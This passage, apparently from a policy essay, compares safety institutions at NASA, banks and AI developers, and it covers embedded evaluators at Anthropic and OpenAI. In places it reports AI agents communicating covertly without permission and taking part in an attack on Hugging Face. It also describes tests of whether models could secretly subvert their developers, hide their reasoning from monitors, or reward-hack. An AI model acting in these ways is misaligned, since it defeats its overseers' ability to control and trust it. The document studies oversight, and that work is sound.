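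With a right of access, the team could have ordered the pictures unless a manager gave a reason to refuse. Without it, the team had to estimate the damage with a formula called Crater, which engineers had tested on projectiles of up to three cubic inches. The foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches. For the tiles, Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this result because the formula had exaggerated damage in tests with small objects and ignored the tile's denser lower layer. A similar formula for the carbon panels, based on tests with ice, predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees. On one possible path, the foam struck a panel at 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that foam was too light to break through.

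So the question of whether the wing would survive became an assumption that the damage resembled earlier damage. On 24 January the engineers told a manager that their analysis showed no threat to the flight, but that large uncertainties remained. He gave Ham's team a spoken summary that mentioned the uncertainty. When Ham asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, he agreed. The official minutes did not mention the strike.

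The analysts share responsibility for the error. By 27 January Rocha and his colleagues had agreed there was no danger to the flight, even though most still wanted pictures. Their written warnings described a range of possible outcomes and did not forecast that Columbia would be lost. In hindsight, the unsent email looks more like a prediction than it was.

Safety staff knew of the requests too. On 22 January Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, raised the possibility of military images with a safety official in Houston and with O'Connor, the head of safety, who did not regard the decision as his and deferred to the shuttle's managers. A week later Card discussed an offer of military help with William Readdy, the head of space flight. Readdy accepted it only if it did not interfere with the mission, and nobody took any pictures.

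Ham's belief that nothing could be done was also untested. At the request of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA later studied what it could have done if it had recognised the damage early. In its scenario, managers asked for pictures on the third day of the flight, found them inconclusive, and sent an astronaut outside on the fifth to look. NASA could then have hurried the shuttle Atlantis to launch while Columbia's crew saved oxygen and water. The Board considered such a rescue difficult but feasible. It would have exposed a second crew to the same risk from foam, and NASA drew up the plan knowing how the flight had ended. But even inconclusive pictures could have prompted a closer look.

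### The Board's remedy

Warwick, who covered the report for FlightGlobal, counted 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before the shuttle flew again. The main organisational proposal was an independent technical authority. Board member Stephen Turcotte explained that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted this authority to control the technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse trends, keep the hazard reports up to date and check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, the shuttle's managers could not have relabelled the foam loss of October 2002. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to control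 the shuttle's safety staff directly and have its own budget.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took three organisations as models. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that submarines can resist and recover from flooding. It began after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people in 1963, and it keeps a short list of strict requirements and makes builders prove with documents that each boat meets them. Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, encourages staff to voice minority opinions and expects managers to look for objections when nobody offers any. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company, checks rockets for the US Air Force and gives its own written opinion on each launch.

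Under these models, someone has to show that the boat or rocket is safe, which reverses the burden of proof that the Debris Assessment Team faced. They are weaker evidence for any particular structure, because the Board chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similarly designed ones that had failed. The Navy's situation also differed from NASA's, since its submarines return to port for inspection, while each shuttle flight put a partly experimental machine through forces that no ground test fully reproduced.

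### What NASA built

NASA created two separate institutions. One, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, opened in 2003 at the Langley Research Center in Virginia. It has a small permanent staff and assembles experts from across NASA, industry and universities to test or analyse difficult problems. It is funded through the Office of the Chief Engineer, so a programme cannot punish it by cutting its budget. Anyone at NASA can ask it to examine a concern, including an engineer in Rocha's position. But the centre can only make recommendations, and it usually starts work when someone brings it a problem.

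The first director of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center was Ralph Roe. In January 2003 he had run the office responsible for the shuttle vehicle, and a mission log lists him among the managers who saw no need for military pictures of Columbia. By contrast, the NRC had chosen Michelson, whose own warning had gone unanswered, to lead its analysis office. Roe knew the programme and how its managers had gone wrong, but an engineer with a complaint about managers might have preferred a director from outside.

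The second institution is technical authority, a formal role that NASA assigns to many people in three fields: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. They work alongside a programme, but the programme does not pay them or control their careers. A manager needs their agreement to depart from a technical requirement or to accept any risk to human life. If they disagree with the manager, the dispute goes up both chains of command, as far as the Administrator if necessary. In some cases the manager can carry on at the programme's risk while the dispute continues.

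NASA's technical authority has real decision-making power, but it falls short of the independent gatekeeper that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended. In 2005, NASA first gave this authority to individual experts, who held warrants under the chief engineer. In 2006 it adopted the present arrangement, which works through the engineering and safety organisations at each centre. The change made the authority easier to run and brought it closer to daily work, but it also spread it among people who share buildings and colleagues with the programmes.

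The Columbia case gives some support to the concern that separate bodies lose touch with the work. The Debris Assessment Team's engineers mostly felt more comfortable with their own chain of command, outside the shuttle programme. Because Rocha's request went through the engineering directorate, managers treated it as a technical wish instead of an operational need. Separation from the programme had made the engineers easier to ignore. Woods's demand that a safety unit be involved as well as independent addresses this danger. Technical authorities are involved in the work, while the Engineering and Safety Center is less so and tries to compensate by having a resident engineer at each NASA centre.

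### Warnings under the new system

The new institutions failed to catch the first large problem after they were set up. When shuttles returned to flight in July 2005, a piece of foam weighing about a pound came off another ramp on the tank, though it missed the shuttle. NASA had spent two and a half years working on foam and had reviewed that ramp, but judged it safe to fly, partly because it had lost little foam in the past. A good record had also misled the agency before the Columbia accident.

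The next flight was the best test of the new arrangements. At the readiness review in June 2006, O'Connor, still head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, both recorded a "no-go" because foam could come off smaller ramps that NASA had not yet redesigned. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, overruled them. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, its crew could shelter at the space station and wait for rescue. For the same reason, O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal. The shuttle landed safely that July.

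In 2003 O'Connor deferred to the shuttle's managers over the pictures. Three years later, in the same job, he formally opposed a launch. The rules had changed by then, but attitudes had also changed after seven deaths, so it is unclear from this episode how much the new structure contributed to his objection. His warning was dated, specific and addressed to the person with the final say. The launch went ahead and the shuttle landed safely, but that does not prove the warning wrong, just as earlier safe landings had not proved foam harmless.

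On 9 December 2015 an advisory committee on the space station, chaired by the former astronaut Thomas Stafford, wrote to NASA about SpaceX's plan to fuel its Falcon 9 rocket with astronauts already on board. The committee thought this broke a safety practice more than 50 years old. On 1 September 2016 a Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad during fuelling for a test, with nobody aboard. The committee had identified fuelling as the dangerous period but had not foreseen the cause, which lay in the rocket's helium tanks. In 2018 NASA approved fuelling with the crew aboard, after SpaceX had redesigned the tanks and the agency had reviewed the hazards.

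Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024 on a test flight meant to last eight to 14 days, and several thrusters failed on the way. According to NASA, the agency reviewed the flight data, ran ground tests at White Sands in New Mexico and brought the spacecraft home empty 93 days after launch. Boeing had argued that it was safe for the crew. NASA's decision to test first and keep the astronauts off the spacecraft while doubt remained was progress from 2003, when engineers had to prove danger before they could get images of Columbia.

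The decision to launch looks worse because thrusters had also failed on Starliner's uncrewed test flight in May 2022, a precursor like the early foam losses. NASA commissioned an independent team in February 2025 to examine the technical, organisational and cultural causes, and the team finished its report that November (NASA Watch, 2026). NASA published the 311-page report on 19 February 2026. The team raised concerns about the programme's leadership as well as the hardware (Central Florida Public Media, *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission*, 2026). NASA now puts the crewed flight in its most serious category of mishap, alongside the two lost shuttles (Astronomy, *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, 2026).

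When NASA launched astronauts on Boeing's Starliner, it had had an independent engineering centre for more than 20 years and technical authorities for nearly as long. Neither prevented the launch, although the spacecraft's thrusters had already given trouble. "We almost did have a really terrible day," NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, said of the flight in ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026).

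## Internal audit and bank-style risk functions

After the Columbia accident, NASA began requiring programme managers to get the agreement of someone outside the programme before accepting a risk to human life. Banks have a related problem, because a trader can earn a bonus this year from a risk that causes a loss several years later. Many banks separate the people who take risks from the people who question them, and have auditors check both. Several researchers want AI developers to copy this arrangement.

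### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional association, publishes the usual description of the arrangement, known as the three lines model. According to Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, most listed companies use it, and it is especially popular in finance. It divides the work as follows:

1. The teams that serve customers own the risks they take and have to manage them.
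2. A risk function, often under a chief risk officer, gives these teams expert help, monitors them and challenges their judgement.
3. Internal audit checks whether the teams and the risk function are doing their jobs, and reports to the board of directors instead of to management.

Suppose a bank's trading desk wants to buy mortgage securities. The head of the desk answers for any losses and must stay within a limit. The risk function monitors the limit and asks whether the desk has underestimated how far house prices could fall. Internal auditors check that the desk has reported all its holdings, that the risk function noticed when the desk went over its limit, and that somebody then acted. They do not decide whether mortgages are a good investment.

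Schuett argues that boards need auditors because outside directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The chief risk officer reports to the directors on how much risk the company is taking, and the chief auditor advises them on how far to trust that report.

Most of the units in the earlier cases resemble a bank's risk function. OpenAI's Preparedness team, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis office and NASA's technical authorities all questioned how other people handled risk. None had the auditor's task of telling a board whether risk management as a whole worked.

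### Internal audit at an AI developer

Schuett argues that methods for assessing AI risk are so immature that some of them are bound to be flawed. Safety tests are his main example. A developer may fail to run an important test, or may run it under conditions that reveal little about real use. The people who test a model during training are often the people building it, and they want to release it. Tests can also mislead if the model recognises them. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, find out what other developers test for, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge optimistic interpretations.

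Internal auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, since staff have an incentive to avoid a costly pause. They could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether compliance is superficial. Schuett would also let them receive complaints from whistleblowers and take these to the board, although he acknowledges that auditors do not typically do this.

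Schuett admits that an internal audit function would add friction. OpenAI spent six months assessing and improving GPT-4 before its release, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that delayed it by further weeks or months. Managers can also informally influence auditors who are independent on paper. The benefits depend on the individual auditors too, and few people understand both AI and auditing. Schuett considers these drawbacks smaller than the benefits, but his case rests on experience in other industries because no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function when he wrote.

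*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) offers a more practical design. It compares options for what auditors should examine, who should employ them, how often they should work and what they may see. It divides the possible subjects of an audit into three layers.

| What auditors examine | Typical questions | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and delay to releases |
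|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do tests for dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour? Do the filters hold under attack? | Fast | High |
| The systems around it | Do access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice? | At a medium rate | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve, escalate or override a decision, and do they have the right information? | Slowly | Low |

A company's own auditors know its systems and can see secrets without sending them outside, but the public may feel that the company is checking its own work. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company operates and has to receive sensitive data. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible option is for the company to employ a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. A safety researcher who moves into audit should wait before auditing controls they helped design.

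The chief auditor reports to the board and proposes an audit plan for its approval. Under professional standards, auditors should have access to everything they need. AI developers have a reason to hesitate to grant this access, since a leak of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could help someone cause a catastrophe. The proposed compromise includes secure rooms, different levels of access for different auditors, and time-limited, monitored sessions.

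Policies and organisation charts show only what a company intends, so auditors need interviews, incident records and, for technical controls, logs and test results to learn whether a control works. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident procedures but failed to patch known flaws before attackers used them in 2017. Auditors who cannot get enough evidence should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance.

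### Whether audit could anticipate a new danger

Auditors check whether controls work, and several failures in 2026 were the kind they look for. At Anthropic, an auditor could have compared the company's description of its biological weapons filters with the contractor traffic that was supposed to pass through them. At OpenAI, an auditor could have asked what a team should do when it sees agents communicating without permission, and would probably have found no clear rule.

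The auditor would also have had to arrive in time. OpenAI's first known warning sign came on 20 April, 82 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An annual audit on a random date would have had a 22% chance (82/365) of falling in that period, and a quarterly audit about 90%. Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months, so an annual audit would have had about a 92% chance of falling in that period. These estimates are generous, because the auditor would also have had to choose the right system and finish the work.

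Gomez and colleagues note that formal audits more than once a year are rare even in high-risk industries, because each one takes weeks and distracts the teams under review. But they estimate that major model releases are about 110 days apart, so more than three would occur between annual audits. They suggest quick reviews of six to eight weeks after a surprise, and automatic checks for controls that change often. For example, software could probably check every day whether a filter is on.

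Two older audits by the General Accounting Office, which was more independent than an internal auditor, give a rough idea of what this kind of foresight can achieve. The office criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handling of operating experience in 1978 and the funding of NASA's safety offices in 1990. Later investigators confirmed both weaknesses, but neither audit would have alerted a manager to the specific faults in the accidents that followed, a relief valve at Three Mile Island and foam on the space shuttle Columbia.

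A danger that nobody has described is even harder to audit, because there is no control to test. In the design proposed by Gomez and colleagues, auditors plan their work from the company's risk profile, so they may not audit a danger missing from it. For example, auditors who worked only from Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe would have had no reason to examine the network connections of a partner's hacking exercises.

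Schuett's one suggestion that goes beyond checking is that auditors could try to use the results of early tests to predict those of later ones. If their predictions failed, managers would learn not to rely on the tests to show what a model might do in other circumstances. The predictions would also have a date and could be proved wrong, unlike most statements AI developers make about risk. However, the auditors would need the skills of a good evaluation team, and they would still be predicting results on tests that somebody had already thought of.

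### Risk officers in the crisis of 2007–2008

Banks lose money often enough, and measure their losses closely enough, for researchers to test whether strong risk functions help. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, did this for American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. They used company filings to collect six facts about each one for every year from 1994 to 2009:

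- whether it had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole enterprise
- whether this person ranked as an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

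Ellul and Yerramilli combined these facts into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of measures that best captures how they vary together. This meant they did not have to choose the weights themselves. Companies disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so if the risk officer was not one of them, the researchers assumed pay just below that of the fifth.

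The sample was the 72 listed companies among the 100 largest at the end of 2007, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. The researchers measured tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses, as the average loss on a bank's shares over their worst 5% of trading days each year. The mean was 4.7% a day.

Banks with a higher average score in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, a smaller share of bad loans, a higher return on assets and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. The relationship with tail risk also held from 1995 to 2010 when the researchers compared each bank with itself in other years. The raw correlation between a bank's score and its tail risk the next year was not statistically significant, but the relationship appeared once the researchers allowed for size and other differences between banks.

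A powerful risk officer may have restrained the traders, or the bank may have become more cautious for some other reason and both cut its risks and promoted its risk officer. Comparing a bank with itself over time rules out permanent traits, such as a conservative culture, as the explanation, but not a change of attitude. Ellul and Yerramilli used further statistical methods to address this and concluded that changes in attitude could not explain the whole result, but they conceded that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

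Even if the risk officers did restrain the traders, they may not have foreseen the crisis. The score is based on rank, pay and committee meetings, not on predictions. An officer who distrusted every large bet would have reduced the losses without any opinion about house prices. In a 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer private-label mortgage securities (bundles of home loans without government backing) and were less active in trading off-balance-sheet derivatives. Foresight about housing would explain the first difference, but general caution would explain both. To tell which it was, researchers would need to check whether the risk officers' reports from before the crisis singled out mortgages.

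An AI developer might benefit from a cautious risk officer even if the officer cannot foresee new dangers, since limiting every large bet can also limit dangers that nobody has identified. But this caution would not address the complaint that safety units fail to anticipate new dangers.

Other evidence supports the link between a risk manager's standing and a lender's losses. Ellul and Yerramilli cite 2009 research by Keys and colleagues that found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay. Banks that had high tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had weaker risk functions than other banks from 1999 to 2009 and, despite that experience, did not strengthen them any faster.

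Only 40% of the banks in the sample had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008. By then they differed in how senior and well paid the officer was, and in how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. A company that only creates the post has therefore done no more than the banks with the weakest risk functions.

### Twelve safety frameworks compared

Most AI developers have not gone even that far, at least in their published rules. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the catastrophic-risk policies that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI developers manage risk.

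Researchers scored AI developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 10% for a bare reference, 25% for limited information, and so on up to 100%. A firm promise scored more than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

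Anthropic had the highest overall score of the 12 companies, 34%, with 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four groups. OpenAI was next with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best rule among the 12 for every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, where developers could borrow most from older industries.

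| Feature | Highest score | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated risk executive | Anthropic, 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%; eight at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI 10%; seven at 0% |
| Central risk function | NVIDIA, 50% | Naver 25%; Magic 10%; nine at 0% |
| Risk committee of the board | Naver and OpenAI, 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine at 10% or below |
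| Process for finding unknown risks | 10% | Nine at 0% |

Stelling and colleagues caution that they scored published promises, not practice or quality. Companies may do more or less than they promise. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA all scored 0% for internal audit because their AI frameworks give auditors no role. This does not mean that they have no auditors, since internal audit is standard in listed companies.

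Microsoft's framework comes closest to the three lines model. It assigns risk decisions to specified types of senior executive, mentions a Chief Responsible AI Officer, and places itself under the company's independent internal audit. It is unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only whether staff followed the procedure. Microsoft also scored 7% for identifying risks, the joint lowest. A company can therefore adopt a bank's risk structure without getting better at noticing dangers it has not already listed.

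Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three governance bodies: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 replaced these names with an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework which body should receive a warning. Version 3.0 also lets the company base deployment decisions partly on how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already created.

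The most important result for anticipating risks is that nearly every framework scored zero on finding unknown ones. Most frameworks cover a few known categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describe no method for noticing dangers outside them. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework promised a dedicated programme for identifying new categories of risk, but the version scored here did not.

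The scores are partly out of date. Anthropic's are based on its May 2025 policy, so they count a commitment to pause that the company removed in February 2026. Anthropic still has a Responsible Scaling Officer, so its 75% for a risk executive would probably stand. OpenAI scored 90% each for its advisory group and its board committee. The company's July 2026 reorganisation would not have changed either score, because it changed who managed the safety teams but not the published framework.

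### Safety teams modelled on independent agencies

The bank model separates functions but leaves the risk officer vulnerable to pressure from the chief executive. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) looks instead to independent agencies such as the US Federal Reserve. The Fed's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. It funds itself with interest on government securities, so Congress cannot withhold its funding. These protections let it resist a president who wants a booming economy before an election.

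Caputo proposes that OpenAI's board ratify appointments to the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, and protect their members from removal. He also proposes a dedicated fund for them that does not depend on the company's growth. He argues that directors need an independent source of information inside the company, so a board committee alone is not enough.

His proposal would have been relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI's management divided the Preparedness team's work among other teams, according to a Financial Times report that OpenAI disputed. Dividing the work would have been harder if the board had protected the team's members. But the proposal mainly increases independence, and would not by itself give the team more access or the power to stop work.

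The comparison with government is also imperfect because a company's board can withdraw a safety team's protection at its next meeting, whereas a president needs Congress to change the law that protects an agency. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but within days he was back and the board was being replaced. Caputo recognises this weakness and thinks companies would need outside regulation as well. He also accepts that protected teams would slow decisions and use resources that could go to beneficial products.

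### The European code and California's law

Governments have begun to require parts of these arrangements. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and these companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

According to Gomez and colleagues, the Code's eighth commitment requires a signatory to decide and document who is responsible for assessing whether it effectively identifies, prioritises, reduces and monitors systemic risks. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. A company may use its own auditors or an outside firm, so the Code does not require it to have an audit department.

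California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Covering internal use matters because OpenAI never meant to release one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

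California's law relies on developers to design their own risk management and on public bodies to verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this approach as a way to gather evidence before governments settle on firmer rules. New York and Illinois have adopted a similar approach. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a developer's framework must be.

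That choice will affect how much the law contributes to foresight. If the state fines companies for breaking their own rules but accepts vague ones, a cautious lawyer will advise a developer to promise little. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were already full of phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". If the state insisted on specific thresholds and named decision-makers, it could compare the frameworks with later events. It would also have to protect developers from punishment for honest forecasts that turned out wrong, or they would stop making them.

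## Outside evaluators placed inside AI developers

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, people who work inside a developer but are employed by another organisation. These evaluators might learn things as early as insiders do while keeping an outsider's freedom to report them.

AI companies had long used outside testers to measure what their models could do and to find safety loopholes, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These testers usually saw a model but little of the company that built it. Even a thorough test of a finished model would not have revealed the message board that OpenAI's agents used in May, or the internet connection in the exercises run by Anthropic's partner.

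Developers also had a commercial reason to favour outside evaluation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies, experts and the Trump administration had promoted it as a way to advance safely without slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead presented it as the first of three steps towards a slower pace.

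### What "employee-like" access meant

Amodei proposed in an essay on 12 September that every leading developer give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would make sure that each developer followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models behaved as intended. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would offer similar access.

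Anthropic explained the phrase six days later in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It said evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff. METR, which had helped investigate the July attack, gave a more technical description in October. It wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as an employee studying the same questions.

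Evaluators need access to both technical material and internal meetings. An evaluator who has read all the training code may still not know why managers let a test resume. Without technical access, they may be unable to check what engineers say in meetings. Employees also learn a good deal by chance, from colleagues at lunch or from arguments on the company's chat system. Much of the later dispute with OpenAI concerned this informal knowledge.

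### Accenture's role at Anthropic

On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the arrangement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

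Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations directly, though it conceded in its announcement that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It is not unusual for a company to pay its own examiner, since listed companies pay their financial auditors. But Accenture also had a large business relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two set up a joint business group, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

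An Accenture evaluator who finds a reason to delay a new Claude model may make work harder for colleagues who sell services built on Claude. This could soften the evaluator's report even if nobody asks for that. But a large consulting company can supply more staff than a small research group, and it would risk a valuable reputation by hiding a serious fault. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will also help, though that knowledge seems more useful for finding problems among customers than in a training run.

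More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they set minimum conditions for an evaluator to count as independent. Leading AI companies should not own or govern it, it should have no other significant commercial business with them, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. Accenture appears to fail the second condition.

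Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people have the skills to evaluate the strongest models, and many of them have worked with one another, so a ban on personal ties would be much harder to enforce than a ban on commercial ones.

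### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. It said they would have access to some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's hope that this access would help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

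| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Main direction of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, flagged behaviour, chosen researchers | Checks claims about past and present models, some of which bear on later ones |
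| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own software | Looks for early signs of trouble |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the agents' actions, and monitoring records from that run | Looks for failures that tests and monitors missed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, chosen researchers | Checks an existing control |

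Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about detection matters most, because clean test results and a clean record mean little if a model can hide its reasoning. Anthropic's August risk report depended on a similar claim. The claim about training is the most useful for prediction, because a training method that rewards subversion may also affect the next model.

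METR has the most freedom to look for something unexpected. Within the chosen run, it can set its own priorities, search the records and design experiments meant to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI found a worrying trend in old training records only after the July attack, and METR might notice a similar trend much sooner. However, METR can examine only one run. The May and July activity on Hugging Face came from different research workloads, so an assessor confined to either would not have seen the resemblance. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors was still under negotiation.

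Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In principle this could give the earliest warning of a harmful tendency, which might be visible in a model's internals before it affects behaviour. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to correct training. thezvi thought this looked like contract work, although he was glad that OpenAI was getting the help. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

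Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (a model cheating to earn a reward). Besides checking these tests, the review may help anticipate risks, because the next unexpected problem could come from a gap in them. A second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would cover how test results influence model release decisions.

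None of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Amodei had included in his proposal. An assessor with that task could have asked in August whether OpenAI's partial pause on Astra satisfied a framework that required it to halt development. The engagements are also short, although Amodei had proposed ongoing access. Apollo's lasts four months, only about as long as the gap between major model releases that Gomez and colleagues estimated, and Transluce's first visit is much shorter. Assessors will not see warning signs that appear after they leave.

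### Which employees the assessors may speak to

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak with. If anyone else approaches an assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

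OpenAI reasonably wants confirmation, because one employee's account may be mistaken or describe a system that has since changed. But half-formed worries are the hardest for a company to confirm, so under these terms an assessor can follow them up but may struggle to report them.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who in her view "help you find your blind spots". She also said none could read the company's Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article cites come from the assessors' own announcements.

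Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made a stronger criticism, arguing that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the July attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators, wrote that Altman had overpromised when he offered employee-like access and that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers for improperly sharing information during an outside safety project. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he thought they could discourage other staff from talking to assessors.

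A list of approved contacts can hide a problem that managers do not know about, so the critics need not assume bad faith. Suppose five people in a research organisation of 1,000 have seen agents leaving messages for one another. If an assessor interviews 30 people picked at random, the chance of meeting at least one of the five is about 14%. If the company instead picks the 30 for their knowledge of an agreed topic, the assessor is more likely to find problems the company already associates with that topic, but probably less likely to find one that nobody has yet associated with it. An assessor who can search the company's chat may find the problem even if only one of the five has mentioned the messages there.

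OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI is right about the standards, and Anthropic made the same point in September. The lack of standards explains why the four assessors' terms differ better than it explains why those terms fall short of what Altman promised, since OpenAI did not need an industry standard to let an assessor read internal messages.

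The need for secrecy is a better argument for the limits. Companies fear that evaluators could take confidential knowledge to a competitor, and chat messages contain legal, commercial and personal matters as well as technical ones. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A company could also open only the channels where engineers discuss training and tests, though someone would have to guess in advance where a warning will appear.

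### The first published findings

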